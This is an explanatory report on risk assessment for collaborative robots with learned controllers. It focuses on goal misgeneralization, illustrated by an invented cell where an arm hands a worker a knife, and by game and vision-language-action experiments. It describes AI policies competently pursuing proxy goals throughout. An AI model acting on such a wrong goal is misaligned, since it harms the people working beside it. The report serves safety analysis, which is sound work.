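# Hazard analysis for learned robot policies whose objectives may not transfer

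## Collaborative robots, learned controllers and the steps of a risk assessment

A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares its workspace with people while it runs. It might hold a part steady while a worker fastens it, or carry tools to a bench. Before the robot is put into use, someone performs a risk assessment, a set procedure for identifying what could hurt a person, how badly and how likely, and what to do about it. The procedure was developed for machines whose movements an engineer had programmed in advance. Some newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a controller that gets its behaviour from demonstrations or rewards and turns sensor readings and instructions into motion. It is usually a neural network. Such a controller can pass every test and then skilfully do something unwanted when the layout or the coworker changes. The question is whether established methods of hazard analysis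 can identify this kind of failure.

### Sharing a workspace

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that this made the safety argument much easier. The engineer only had to show that the fence kept people out, and could mostly ignore what the robot did inside it. That argument doesn't work for a robotic co-worker, which has to get near people to be useful.

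The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), covers the robot itself, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the installation around it. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on the task as much as the arm. ISO contrasts handling a small hot metal bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, defines a collaborative application as one in which the robot application and the operator are inside the same safeguarded space during at least one part of the robot's sequence. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the usual techniques for protecting the operator. The operator can lead the arm by hand, sensors can slow the robot or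 keep it at a distance as people approach, or built-in limits on power and force can keep a collision from doing serious harm.

Part 2 defines three terms, each of which includes the one before. A robot is the arm, its control and the means of programming it. A robot system adds the end-effector (the gripper or tool on the end of the arm) and the sensors that go with it. A robot application adds the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program. The assessment covers the whole application, so it includes the task program, which the policy roughly replaces in a cell with a learned controller.

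### Programmed and learned control

George Devol filed the patent for the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1954. It stored its movements as step-by-step digital commands (ANSI, *ISO 10218-1:2025*). Robots still have a teach mode and an automatic mode, and a conventional program replays in automatic mode what an operator entered in teach mode. An assessor can step through such a program and see each position the arm will visit. If somebody moves a part, the arm will still go to the old position, but this failure is easy to foresee.

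Imitation learning, which Eder and colleagues call learning from demonstration, uses supervised learning to fit a policy to recordings of a person or another robot doing the task. Some methods map observations directly to actions, while others first infer a model of the world and a reward, or plan from actions with known preconditions and effects. Copying the demonstration is often not enough. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum, and its hand moved quite differently from the human demonstrator's because its grip and hand structure were different. They conclude that a safety assessment of the demonstration may not hold for the learned behaviour.

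In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, for each. Training makes it favour the actions that lead to the highest total reward. The robot has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, so training it beside a person is itself a hazard.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It starts from networks that already connect pictures with words. OpenVLA, for example, combines two pretrained image encoders. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish training such a model from running it. While the robot runs, new images change its next action, but only training changes the model's parameters. A deployed VLA can therefore produce movements that nobody has seen before, even though its parameters are fixed. Gao and colleagues also warn that a skill learned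 under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes.

### The example cell

The example below uses an invented robot cell, with details chosen to make the difficulty easy to see.

A cobot arm stands beside a four-slot tool rack. A worker asks for a tool by name, and the arm fetches it and hands it over. The policy learned the job by imitation from 400 demonstrations. In all of them, the torque driver was in slot 1 and the deburring knife, a blade for scraping rough edges off metal, was in slot 3. The worker was always right-handed and stood on the east side of the bench. The cell passes its risk assessment and goes into service. Later, somebody swaps the driver and the knife, and a seated, left-handed worker takes over.

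Throughout training, "bring the torque driver" and "bring whatever is in slot 1" required the same movement, so no one can tell from the demonstrations which of the two the policy learned. A programmed arm would also bring the knife after the swap. But unlike the policy, it would have the coordinates of slot 1 written in its program, where an engineer could read them and then put a warning label on the rack.

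### The words an assessor uses

The vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010). Harm means physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and can be always present, like a moving blade, or appear suddenly, like an unexpected start-up. (STPA, a method of hazard analysis that starts from how a system is controlled, uses "hazard" for a state of the whole system.) A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to a hazard, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. In the example cell, the knife edge is the hazard, the handover is the hazardous situation, and the arm presenting a blade to someone expecting a driver is the hazardous event.

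Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Intended use means using the machine according to the instructions that come with it. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, such as putting a tool back in the wrong slot.

A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk. The standard examples are monitored stops and speed limits, which engineers build to a rated reliability. If the assessor counts on a learned policy to keep the blade pointing away from the worker, the policy is performing a safety function, even if the documentation doesn't call it one.

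ISO's definition of a failure, the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, also fits learned control badly. ISO notes that the concept does not apply to items made only of software, and nothing in the network breaks when the arm reaches for the wrong slot. "Malfunction" fits better because it covers any case where the machine does not perform its intended function, though someone still has to specify what the designer intended.

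### The five steps

ISO 12100 sets out five steps in a fixed order, which the designer repeats until the remaining risk is low enough. The first four make up the risk assessment and the fifth is risk reduction. The 2010 edition is in force, but a draft of its successor, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps these steps and mentions artificial intelligence, so it is the more interesting text to apply to the example cell.

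The designer begins by defining the limits of the machine, which are who will use it and for what, how far it moves, how much room people need around it, and how long its parts last. The draft's use limits include the users' dominant hand, size and strength, as well as limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data that trained it. A careful designer could therefore write "right-handed, standing worker" into the limits of the example cell and attach a description of the 400 demonstrations.

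Next, the designer identifies the hazards in every task that people perform around the machine, from setting up and teaching to clearing jams and cleaning. The designer considers the machine working normally, the machine malfunctioning, and the operator behaving in unintended ways. The draft adds the "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of applied AI to the causes of malfunction. This entry does not fit the example cell, because the policy's weights are the same on the day of the swap as on the day of approval. "Design error or deficiency" fits better, but an assessor can list the wrong fetch there only after thinking of it.

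The designer then estimates the risk of each hazardous situation, starting with severity. ISO tells designers to consider the worst harm that can realistically occur, even when it is not very probable. Probability depends on how much people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. Most of this is manageable for the example cell. The worker is exposed at every handover, a cut hand is a realistic injury, and a worker who is watching the arm may pull away in time. It is harder to estimate how often the arm will bring the knife to someone who asked for the driver. ISO suggests using reliability statistics, accident history and comparison with other risks. A test on the original rack could easily show no wrong fetches, but that result would not help estimate the rate on the swapped rack. ISO warns against inferring low risk from a clean accident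 record, and acknowledges that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible.

Evaluation means judging whether the risk needs to be reduced further. The draft bases this judgment on what society currently accepts, with legal requirements as the minimum.

If the risk is still too high, the designer reduces it with three kinds of measures, in order of priority. The first is inherently safe design, such as removing the knife from the rack or choosing one with a retracting blade. The second is safeguarding, which uses guards and devices such as scanners that stop the arm. The last is information for use, which means instructions, signs and warnings. A notice reading "do not move the tools" belongs here, and it works only as long as everyone obeys it. ISO prefers measures built in at the design stage because they are usually more effective than ones left to the user.

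### Who does the assessing

The robot maker follows Part 1 of ISO 10218, which treats the arm as partly completed machinery. The maker cannot know whether the arm will hold a box of tissues or a blade. The integrator combines the arm with a gripper, a program and a workplace, so it has to establish what the arm will hold and follow Part 2. The user, usually the employer, receives an instruction handbook from the integrator and runs the cell according to it.

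One company can hold several of these roles. Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group behind the revision, notes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that many end users buy equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 then applies to them. Similarly, under ISO's draft of the new ISO 12100, a user who makes safety-relevant modifications can count as the designer. Part 2's introduction names designers, manufacturers, suppliers and integrators among the parties, but does not separately list whoever trains a policy. In the example cell, the trainer might be the integrator who recorded the demonstrations or a software supplier who has never seen the rack.

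### Where the standards stand

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025 and now lists the 2011 editions as withdrawn. According to ANSI, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. Much of the added text spells out what the old editions only implied. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, up from a handful in the old one.

The revision also incorporated into Part 2 most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). This technical specification for collaborative applications is the source of the familiar limits on contact force and separation distance. ISO still lists it as published and due for revision. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body, lists it as the predecessor of a new standard on how much contact the human body can take. Work on the new standard began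 in June 2025.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the old and new editions of Part 1, finds that the new one replaces a chapter on identifying hazards with a single requirement to perform a risk assessment according to ISO 12100:2010. Risk assessment under Part 1 therefore depends on that standard's general procedure, which is also under revision. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a further draft, open for comment until September 2026.

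The United States adopted both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025 and added a third part for users, which has no ISO counterpart (The Robot Report, *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots*, 2026).

### The assumption that everything is finished

Eder and colleagues, writing while ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft, noted that its risk assessment depended on the hardware, software, workplace and task all being available in finished form beforehand. It also depended on the assessors being able to predict and counter every hazardous operating condition before the robot went into service. They thought this was "inherently at odds" with letting workers teach a robot new tasks on the spot, since each new task would need its own assessment, and so would the teaching.

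Their remedy was to leave part of the checking until the robot is operating. If engineers can write the safety requirements in a form that a machine can test, a monitor can watch the robot and block any behaviour that breaks them. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing, rather than everything it might do. This suits a requirement such as a speed limit. "Bring the tool that the worker asked for" is much harder to write in that form, because the monitor would have to recognise tools at least as well as the policy does.

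The 2014 objection concerns robots that learn on the job, and the robot in the example cell does not. Its arm, network weights, rack and task are all complete on the day of approval, so on paper the old assumption holds. But nobody has established how those weights will behave with a different rack and a different person, and having the finished software does not answer that. Guidance from ISO (2021) on machine learning in machinery covers systems designed to act within specific limits, and excludes those designed to act beyond them with unpredictable effects. The integrator of the example cell would claim in good faith to be within the limits. The draft of ISO 12100 calls for new information when the machine needs modification, but whether swapping the positions of two tools counts as a modification is partly a legal question. It would help if the original assessment had listed the tool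 positions among the limits. An assessor using the draft's checklist would probably record the worker's dominant hand, which is on the list, but the list does not include which slot the driver was in.

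## What it means for a robot to pursue the wrong goal competently

After the swap in the example cell, the arm reaches into slot 1, closes its gripper on the deburring knife and holds it out to a worker who asked for the torque driver. The movement is smooth and looks normal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays capable in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal, a different objective that matched the intended one throughout training.

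### Why the demonstrations cannot settle it

The driver was in slot 1 in all 400 demonstrations, so a policy that looks for the driver and a policy that goes to slot 1 get the same training error. Another 4,000 demonstrations on the same rack would not change that. Which policy training produces depends on factors the requirements don't specify, such as the network's design and its random starting weights.

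"Offer the tool at a fixed point east of the bench" is another proxy that fits every demonstration as well as "offer the tool to the worker's free hand" does. For a seated worker, that fixed point could be at face height.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this formally. Two objectives are ambiguous over a set of training situations if, in each situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. They diverge substantially if, in some situation outside that set, every policy that is optimal for the second objective does very badly by the first. A policy misgeneralizes in that situation if it does well by the second objective. Without this last condition, the definition would also cover a policy that stops working on a new rack.

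### The first examples

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, using simple video games. In CoinRun, a character runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

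Policies can also learn proxies other than position. In a maze game, the same team rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, and the network happened to learn colour.

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions necessary for a policy to pursue the wrong goal competently. Training must be varied enough for the skill to carry over, and some proxy must match the intended goal in training but differ from it later. The first condition may not hold in the example cell, though it appears to. Moving the rack five centimetres would test it. If the gripper closes on air, the policy has only memorised a path. If the arm corrects for the move but still takes whatever is in slot 1, the policy has learned a skill and is using it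 for the wrong goal.

The name "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization* extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system. The extension is needed to cover the example cell, because its policy learned from demonstrations. In a case very close to the example cell's, they showed a language model ten dialogues about evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables, in which the model asks for the missing values and then answers. Given "6 + 2", the model asked, "What's 6?" The dialogues fitted "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well.

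In another case, a simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it often had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent still followed, collecting penalties that were visible in its own input. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was the better outcome, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while the agent that competently followed the bot scored far below zero.

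This distinction matters for safety. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving a policy's predictions of the results of its actions would normally reduce incompetent behaviour, but can make things worse if the goal is wrong, because the policy plans more competently towards it. In the example cell, a better gripper would deliver the knife more reliably.

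### Failures that look similar

An accident investigator who finds a worker with a cut hand could suspect several other causes. The table gives one invented case of each.

| Failure | Case in the example cell | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | After the swap, the arm smoothly delivers the knife from slot 1. | The arm performs a recognisable task well, but it is the wrong task. |
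| Capability failure | The arm hesitates in front of the seated worker and drops the driver. | The movement does not accomplish any recognisable task. |
| Perception error | Glare on the lens makes the knife look like the driver. | With better lighting, the arm brings the driver from the same rack. |
| Wrongly written reward | The trainer rewards fast delivery of any tool, and the arm brings the nearest one. | The policy scores well on the reward as written. |
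| Component fault | A slipping joint sensor puts the gripper one slot off. | The policy chose the right slot, and a new sensor cures the fault. |
| Operator misuse | The worker asks for the knife and grabs it by the blade before the arm stops. | The arm was doing the intended task. |

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrongly written reward from goal misgeneralization by how well the policy scores on the reward it was trained with. A policy that exploits a bad reward scores highly, whereas a misgeneralizing policy scores poorly. In imitation learning, the counterpart of a bad reward is bad demonstrations, such as those in which the demonstrator always offers the knife blade first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both problems at once.

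Misuse can also overlap with goal misgeneralization. If the handbook forbids moving the tools, swapping them was misuse. The swap created the situation, but the policy's response to it is a separate cause, which an investigator might overlook after finding the misuse. A designer who foresees the swap still has to deal with that response.

The hardest case to classify is when the camera captures the tools correctly but the policy doesn't use the information. Suppose an engineer can read from the network's internal activity that the knife is now in slot 1, and the arm still fetches it instead of the driver. Calling this a perception error would be misleading, since a better camera wouldn't change the result. But it is also odd to say the policy can fetch the driver if it has never chosen a tool by its appearance.

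Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little extra tuning to perform well, compared with learning the task from scratch. If 20 demonstrations on the swapped rack fix the policy, it already had the capability and the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. If it takes another 400, the failure looks more like one of capability. The boundary is a matter of degree. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot near it, whose vision-language-action model visually tracks an object as it moves, but tracks the wrong object. The injury to a worker is the same in either case, but the distinction matters to whoever has to choose the remedy.

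### Training against the worst layout

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines which kinds of training allow this failure. It first sorts layouts by whether they can expose a given proxy. A layout is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A layout is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. The original rack is non-distinguishing, and the swapped rack is distinguishing.

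Let α be the share of distinguishing layouts in training, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score a trained policy may fall and still count as acceptable. They prove in their first theorem that, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment if α ≤ ε. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing layouts and at most one point on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In the example cell α is zero, so the condition holds even when ε is zero, and perfect training on the 400 demonstrations could still produce the slot-1 policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate how often training will produce it.

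Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best achievable score in a layout and the policy's score. A second program, the adversary, searches for layouts where regret is high, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ignores the cheese in a maze, the adversary keeps moving the cheese. The ideal result is a minimax policy, one with the smallest possible worst-case regret. When the policy can observe the whole layout, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε in every layout (their second theorem). This rules out serious goal misgeneralization in the layouts the adversary can choose. If the simulator for the example cell cannot move a tool to another slot, the guarantee does not cover the swap. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare layouts.

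The experiments used a simulated mouse in small grid mazes. In one game the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the proxy was to go to that corner. In another the cheese was usually on a dish. In a third the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and the proxy was to hoard keys.

A mouse that scores low in a maze where the cheese has moved may just be lost. The researchers therefore also measured each policy's return on ordinary mazes, to confirm that it could still navigate, and its proxy return on the distinguishing mazes, where it got a point for reaching the corner even though no policy had trained on that reward. Low true return with high proxy return indicates a wrong goal, while a lost mouse would score low on both. The hoarding proxy was harder to write as a reward, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying instead. For the example cell, the equivalent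 is to record how often the arm delivers the requested tool and how often it delivers whatever is in the old slot.

In the corner and key games, ordinary training on a fixed mix of random mazes produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the intended one. About 1% was enough in the dish game, compared with 2% in CoinRun. Because the share needed varies this much across rather similar games, an integrator cannot look up how many rearranged racks to include.

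Regret-based training did better in most cases. In the corner game, every version worked when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The strongest version edits difficult mazes to make more of them and uses the exact best score for each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 0.001%. But that score was available only because a program can solve a small maze exactly. With a realistic estimate of the best score, the same method did worse in the key game than ordinary training. When there were no distinguishing mazes, as in the example cell, it succeeded only if its edits could create them.

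The mazes also clearly illustrate the borderline case of unused information. The network received the cheese's position in a separate input channel, so no camera could have misread it, but the mouse still went to the corner. In the dish game, the researchers had encoded the dish in six channels and the cheese in one. When they cut the dish to one channel, even ordinary training became fairly robust. The input format had made the wrong goal more likely, and a machine risk assessment seems very unlikely to list such a detail.

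### Whether a network has goals at all

An engineer may object that a network only turns numbers into other numbers, and that "goal" is a metaphor. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the philosophical version of this argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system. They also raise a problem of granularity, since a mouse in a maze could be pursuing this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Likewise, the arm in the example cell might be fetching "the tool in slot 1", "the leftmost tool" or "the tool nearest the base".

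Langosco and colleagues tried to measure goal-directedness by comparing how well two models explain a path through a grid, one of an agent heading for some goal square and one of a fixed rule with no goal. The comparison gave a misgeneralizing path a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and a path that ended in confusion about 7%. But the method needs a complete list of possible goals, which was easy for a small grid and, as they acknowledge, quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

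A common view is that safety analysis can do without inner goals. The definition from Shah and colleagues requires only that someone can view the behaviour as performing a task well, and it explicitly does not require the model to represent or desire a goal. Describing behaviour this way is then useful if it helps to predict that behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with 108 agents in mazes that each contained two objects, counting which object each agent reached first. It gave every object a score for each agent, fitted to part of the data, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs. Training had not required the agents to be so consistent. In these toy mazes, describing the agents as pursuing goals clearly helped to predict their behaviour.

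Experiments can also settle some questions about how finely to describe an agent's goal. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the end wall. When the researchers let it pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there.

For hazard analysis the reply is good enough. If "slot 1" and "leftmost tool" predict the same movement in every layout the cell will ever have, the analyst can ignore the difference. If they predict different movements in some layout, someone can test the robot in that layout. The objection still matters in practice, because the list of possible proxies is open-ended and an analyst can check only the ones that somebody thinks of. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that evaluators who look only at behaviour can confuse a missing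 skill with a missing goal, and recommend examining the network's internal activity as well. That would help with the borderline case, though few integrators could do it today.

### Four questions for each method

The methods of risk assessment differ too much to compare step by step, so this report compares them using the four questions below. The questions were written for this comparison. No standard or paper prescribes them, and someone with other priorities could reasonably choose different ones.

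1. Can the method state the hazard? Its vocabulary must have room for a robot with no broken parts that skilfully does the wrong task. "Robot malfunctions" is too vague, because it does not separate the knife delivery from a dropped driver. The statement also has to include the harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) shows that existing definitions of goal misgeneralization use different reference points for poor performance, such as low reward or the distance from an optimal policy. Neither separates bringing the wrong screwdriver from bringing a blade.

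2. Does the method prompt the analyst to find it? Anyone can write down the slot-1 proxy after reading about it here. A useful method would lead an analyst who had never heard of goal misgeneralization to ask what stayed constant in all 400 demonstrations, and what the arm would do if it changed.

3. Can anyone estimate the likelihood? Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were built to show the failure, so they reveal little about how common it is. They suggest measuring how often a change in some constant feature of training exposes a wrong goal. Brown and Young went some way towards prediction, forecasting agents' preferences from their training history alone, but they used one network design in one kind of maze. A method can pass without producing a precise number, so long as its estimate rests on evidence about changed layouts.

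4. Does the method lead to a measure that someone can verify? "Retrain with more varied data" does not pass by itself, since nobody knows in advance how much variety is enough. Taking the knife off the rack does, because an inspector can look at the rack.

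## Evidence from robots in new layouts and with new people

Most of the examples in the previous section were games. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues reported looking for the same failure in two vision-language-action models that can control real arms, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. Their study is probably the closest published match to the example cell, and it includes a real arm that learned a fetching task from 400 demonstrations.

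### Changes that alter the right action

Chen and colleagues sort their tests by whether the change being tested alters the correct action. Let a*(s, ℓ) be the action that a scene s and an instruction ℓ require. Moving to a new scene s′ or a new wording ℓ′ is a nuisance change if a*(s′, ℓ′) = a*(s, ℓ), and a counterfactual change otherwise. In the example cell, painting the rack blue is a nuisance change, and swapping the driver and the knife is a counterfactual change. A policy that always reaches into slot 1 could pass any number of nuisance tests.

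π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 were both tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks in four groups. An extension called LIBERO-PRO rewords the instructions, changes how objects look, swaps their positions or changes the task. The table gives success rates in per cent over 500 attempts, with π0.5 first.

| Task group | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | Different task |
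|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98 / 94 | 98 / 89 | 98 / 93 | 47 / 1 | 53 / 51 |
| Object | 99 / 96 | 99 / 98 | 94 / 86 | 18 / 0 | 11 / 9 |
| Goal | 96 / 94 | 95 / 94 | 89 / 76 | 34 / 2 | 21 / 10 |
| Long | 92 / 89 | 91 / 88 | 67 / 55 | 9 / 0 | 17 / 10 |

On the Object tasks, π0.5 copes very well with two of the four kinds of change and very badly with the other two. A reader who saw only its average over all four, about 56%, could mistake it for a mediocre policy.

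The benchmark's released code gave the policy the old instruction but scored it on the new task. Chen and colleagues corrected this error before testing. They also wrote a scripted controller that was given the exact object positions. It completed 90 of 100 different-task attempts in the Object group, so the low scores there don't mean that the tasks were impossible.

### What the arm did instead

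The team ran 381 more simulated probes of π0.5, with targeted changes, to find out whether the arm was executing poorly or competently doing the wrong task. An annotator watched each probe and compared the arm's behaviour with the original behaviour, the behaviour now required, and the other tasks in the training data.

The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the probes. It repeated the original task in 52% of all probes, carried out another demonstrated task in 15%, and occasionally combined pieces of several. In 27%, it did what the changed scene or instruction required, or came close. The movement was unrecognisable in only 4%. Two kinds of probe made changes that could leave the familiar behaviour correct. When these are excluded, the familiar share rises to 87% of the remaining 291 probes.

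Chen and colleagues call these attempts "retrieval-like", a label for what the arm visibly did. They do not claim that the network literally looks up a stored trajectory. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the probes and agreed with the first about whether the behaviour was retrieval-like in 91% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78. Agreement was weaker on the finest seven-way labels (kappa 0.61), so the 69% is more reliable than its breakdown.

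When the team changed several parts of an instruction at once, the arm switched to a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 attempts, so the policy was not simply ignoring the instruction. The new wording affected which demonstrated task the arm performed, but did not get it to perform the requested one.

The arm also responded to where the object was, rather than replaying fixed coordinates. When the team moved the target object by 10 cm, the arm adjusted and was right or nearly right in 25 of 30 attempts. When they swapped the target with another object, it still chose the old slot in 25 of 30. They then combined the two changes, putting the wrong object in the old slot and shifting it by 10 cm. In all nine of these probes, a small sample, the arm went for the object in the old slot and tracked it smoothly to its new position. This test is very similar to moving the example cell's rack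 by five centimetres after the swap.

GR00T-N1.7 had similar results on the same 381 probes, with 73% retrieval-like, 14% correct or nearly correct, and 13% collapsed. The two policies share no component in the part that produces movement, so the fault is unlikely to be specific to one design.

### Changing the choice from inside

In π0.5, one part of the network processes the images and the instruction, and another part uses the first part's internal state to generate movement. Chen and colleagues took 45 probes in which the arm had performed the wrong demonstrated task. They compared the first part's internal state in each probe with the states that the ten training instructions produce in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 probes, the closest match was the state for the task that the arm performed. When they compared only the wording of the instructions, the closest match was that task in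 22 probes.

A correlation like this could be incidental, so while the arm worked on one task, they repeatedly replaced the internal state with one computed from another task's instruction and starting scene. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts and in none of the 200 controls. The same kind of intervention redirected GR00T-N1.7 in 121 of 200 attempts and in none of the controls.

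This is good evidence that the internal state influences which object the arm goes for, but weaker evidence of anything like a stored goal. No redirected arm completed the other task. The replacement also cut the policy off from its live view of the scene, which may be partly why it stopped completing the original task. The effect also varied between pairs of tasks. With π0.5, the replacement redirected the arm every time for 25 of the 50 pairs and never for 21.

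### The same number of demonstrations, spread over more layouts

In the LIBERO training data, the instruction nearly always determined the movement. Both policies learn by reducing the squared error between their output and the demonstrations, and a policy can achieve a low error by choosing the movement from the instruction and using the camera only for fine adjustments. Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the demonstrations to all of them, but success after swaps and task changes stayed at least 34 points below success on the unchanged tasks.

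Their remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, pairs demonstrations that have the same instruction but different scenes, so that the arm has to move differently in each, and trains on both demonstrations together. In simulation, they made the second demonstration by mirroring or shifting the scene, replaying the movement adapted to it, and keeping the result if it succeeded. Average success after swaps rose from 36% to 59%, and after task changes from 21% to 28%. Most of the improvement after swaps came from the extra scenes. Pairing them added another 2 to 5 percentage points in three of the four task groups.

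The two scenes must also look different enough for the policy to distinguish them. In an early version, the team mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the unchanged tasks fell from 94% to 24%. An integrator who adds demonstrations on a swapped rack could have the same problem if the driver and the knife have similar handles and little else is in the camera's view.

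The test on a real arm used a UR5e, a cobot from Universal Robots, which had to pick up a named object and put it in a box. One policy learned from 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and the others from 400 spread evenly over four layouts. When the team moved the objects and the box to new positions, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. Spreading the demonstrations raised this to 30, and also pairing them raised it to 35. When two cans swapped places, success rose from 4 of 20 to 20 of 20 with a version that had never trained on that arrangement. In the original layout, success fell slightly, from 40 of 40 to 37. These figures count partial grasps as failures, so they don't show how often the single-layout policy reached for the wrong can.

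The integrator of the example cell could apparently have avoided much of the problem without recording more demonstrations. But the remedy only teaches a policy to respond to factors that someone thought to vary. Every instruction in the Spatial group named the same black bowl, while the bowl's destination varied across the training data. After retraining, when the instruction gave a new destination, the policy wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 attempts, down from 29. When the instruction named a different object, the policy still picked up the bowl. Similarly, training the arm on four arrangements of the tool rack would teach it nothing about left-handed workers.

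### How shortcuts get into robot data

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, explain how large robot datasets end up with the same weakness by accident. They divide what a robot observes into factors that should determine its action (u), such as the instruction, and factors that should not (v), such as the camera angle. A policy can use the camera angle as a shortcut when u and v are dependent in the training data, so that p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v), because the angle then gives information about the right action, which it would not if they were independent.

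They measure the dependence between two factors u and v with the normalised mutual information, 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)). The entropy H measures how varied a factor is, in bits, and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose a dataset combines equal amounts of data from two laboratories that share no tasks or camera angles, and that the factors u and v are independent within each laboratory. The dependence between u and v in the combined dataset is then 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of both factors in both laboratories. If each laboratory films one task from one angle, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. If each films four tasks from four angles, with every combination equally frequent, C is 8 bits and the dependence is 1/3. A second result gives an upper limit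 on the dependence, and this limit falls towards zero as the laboratories share more tasks and angles. In the example cell, the tool's name and its slot determine each other, so the dependence would be 1.

Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes, has both weaknesses. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that each was much less visually varied than ordinary image datasets, and that the sub-datasets hardly overlapped. In a simulator, they then instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one sub-dataset, and the Coke task appeared only in another.

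Controlled experiments on LIBERO used training sets built from two halves, each with its own camera angles and object positions, and tested policies on the combinations left out of training. More variety within the halves, or a smaller gap between them, generally reduced the shortcut, though one policy that took no written instructions did not benefit from more object positions. But when the number of camera angles rose from 2 to 10 and each task had its own angle, one policy's success on the left-out combinations dropped to zero, because the angle now identified the task even more precisely.

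After training on two objects, each filmed from a different angle, a real arm running π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in only 20% of attempts when the angles were swapped. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both angles raised this to 75%, and human judges no longer saw any shortcut behaviour. Generating artificial images from the missing angles raised success from 20% to only 55%. Another remedy, digitally swapping objects between images, reduced the judges' shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

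The third object is interesting because the original two stayed tied to their camera angles. An equivalent for the example cell might be to demonstrate a hex key in every slot and leave the driver and the knife where they are, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough. The study also does not identify which shortcuts a policy learns from the whole collection, so an integrator who buys a pretrained policy can't get a list of them to check.

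### Larger robot datasets and general-purpose models

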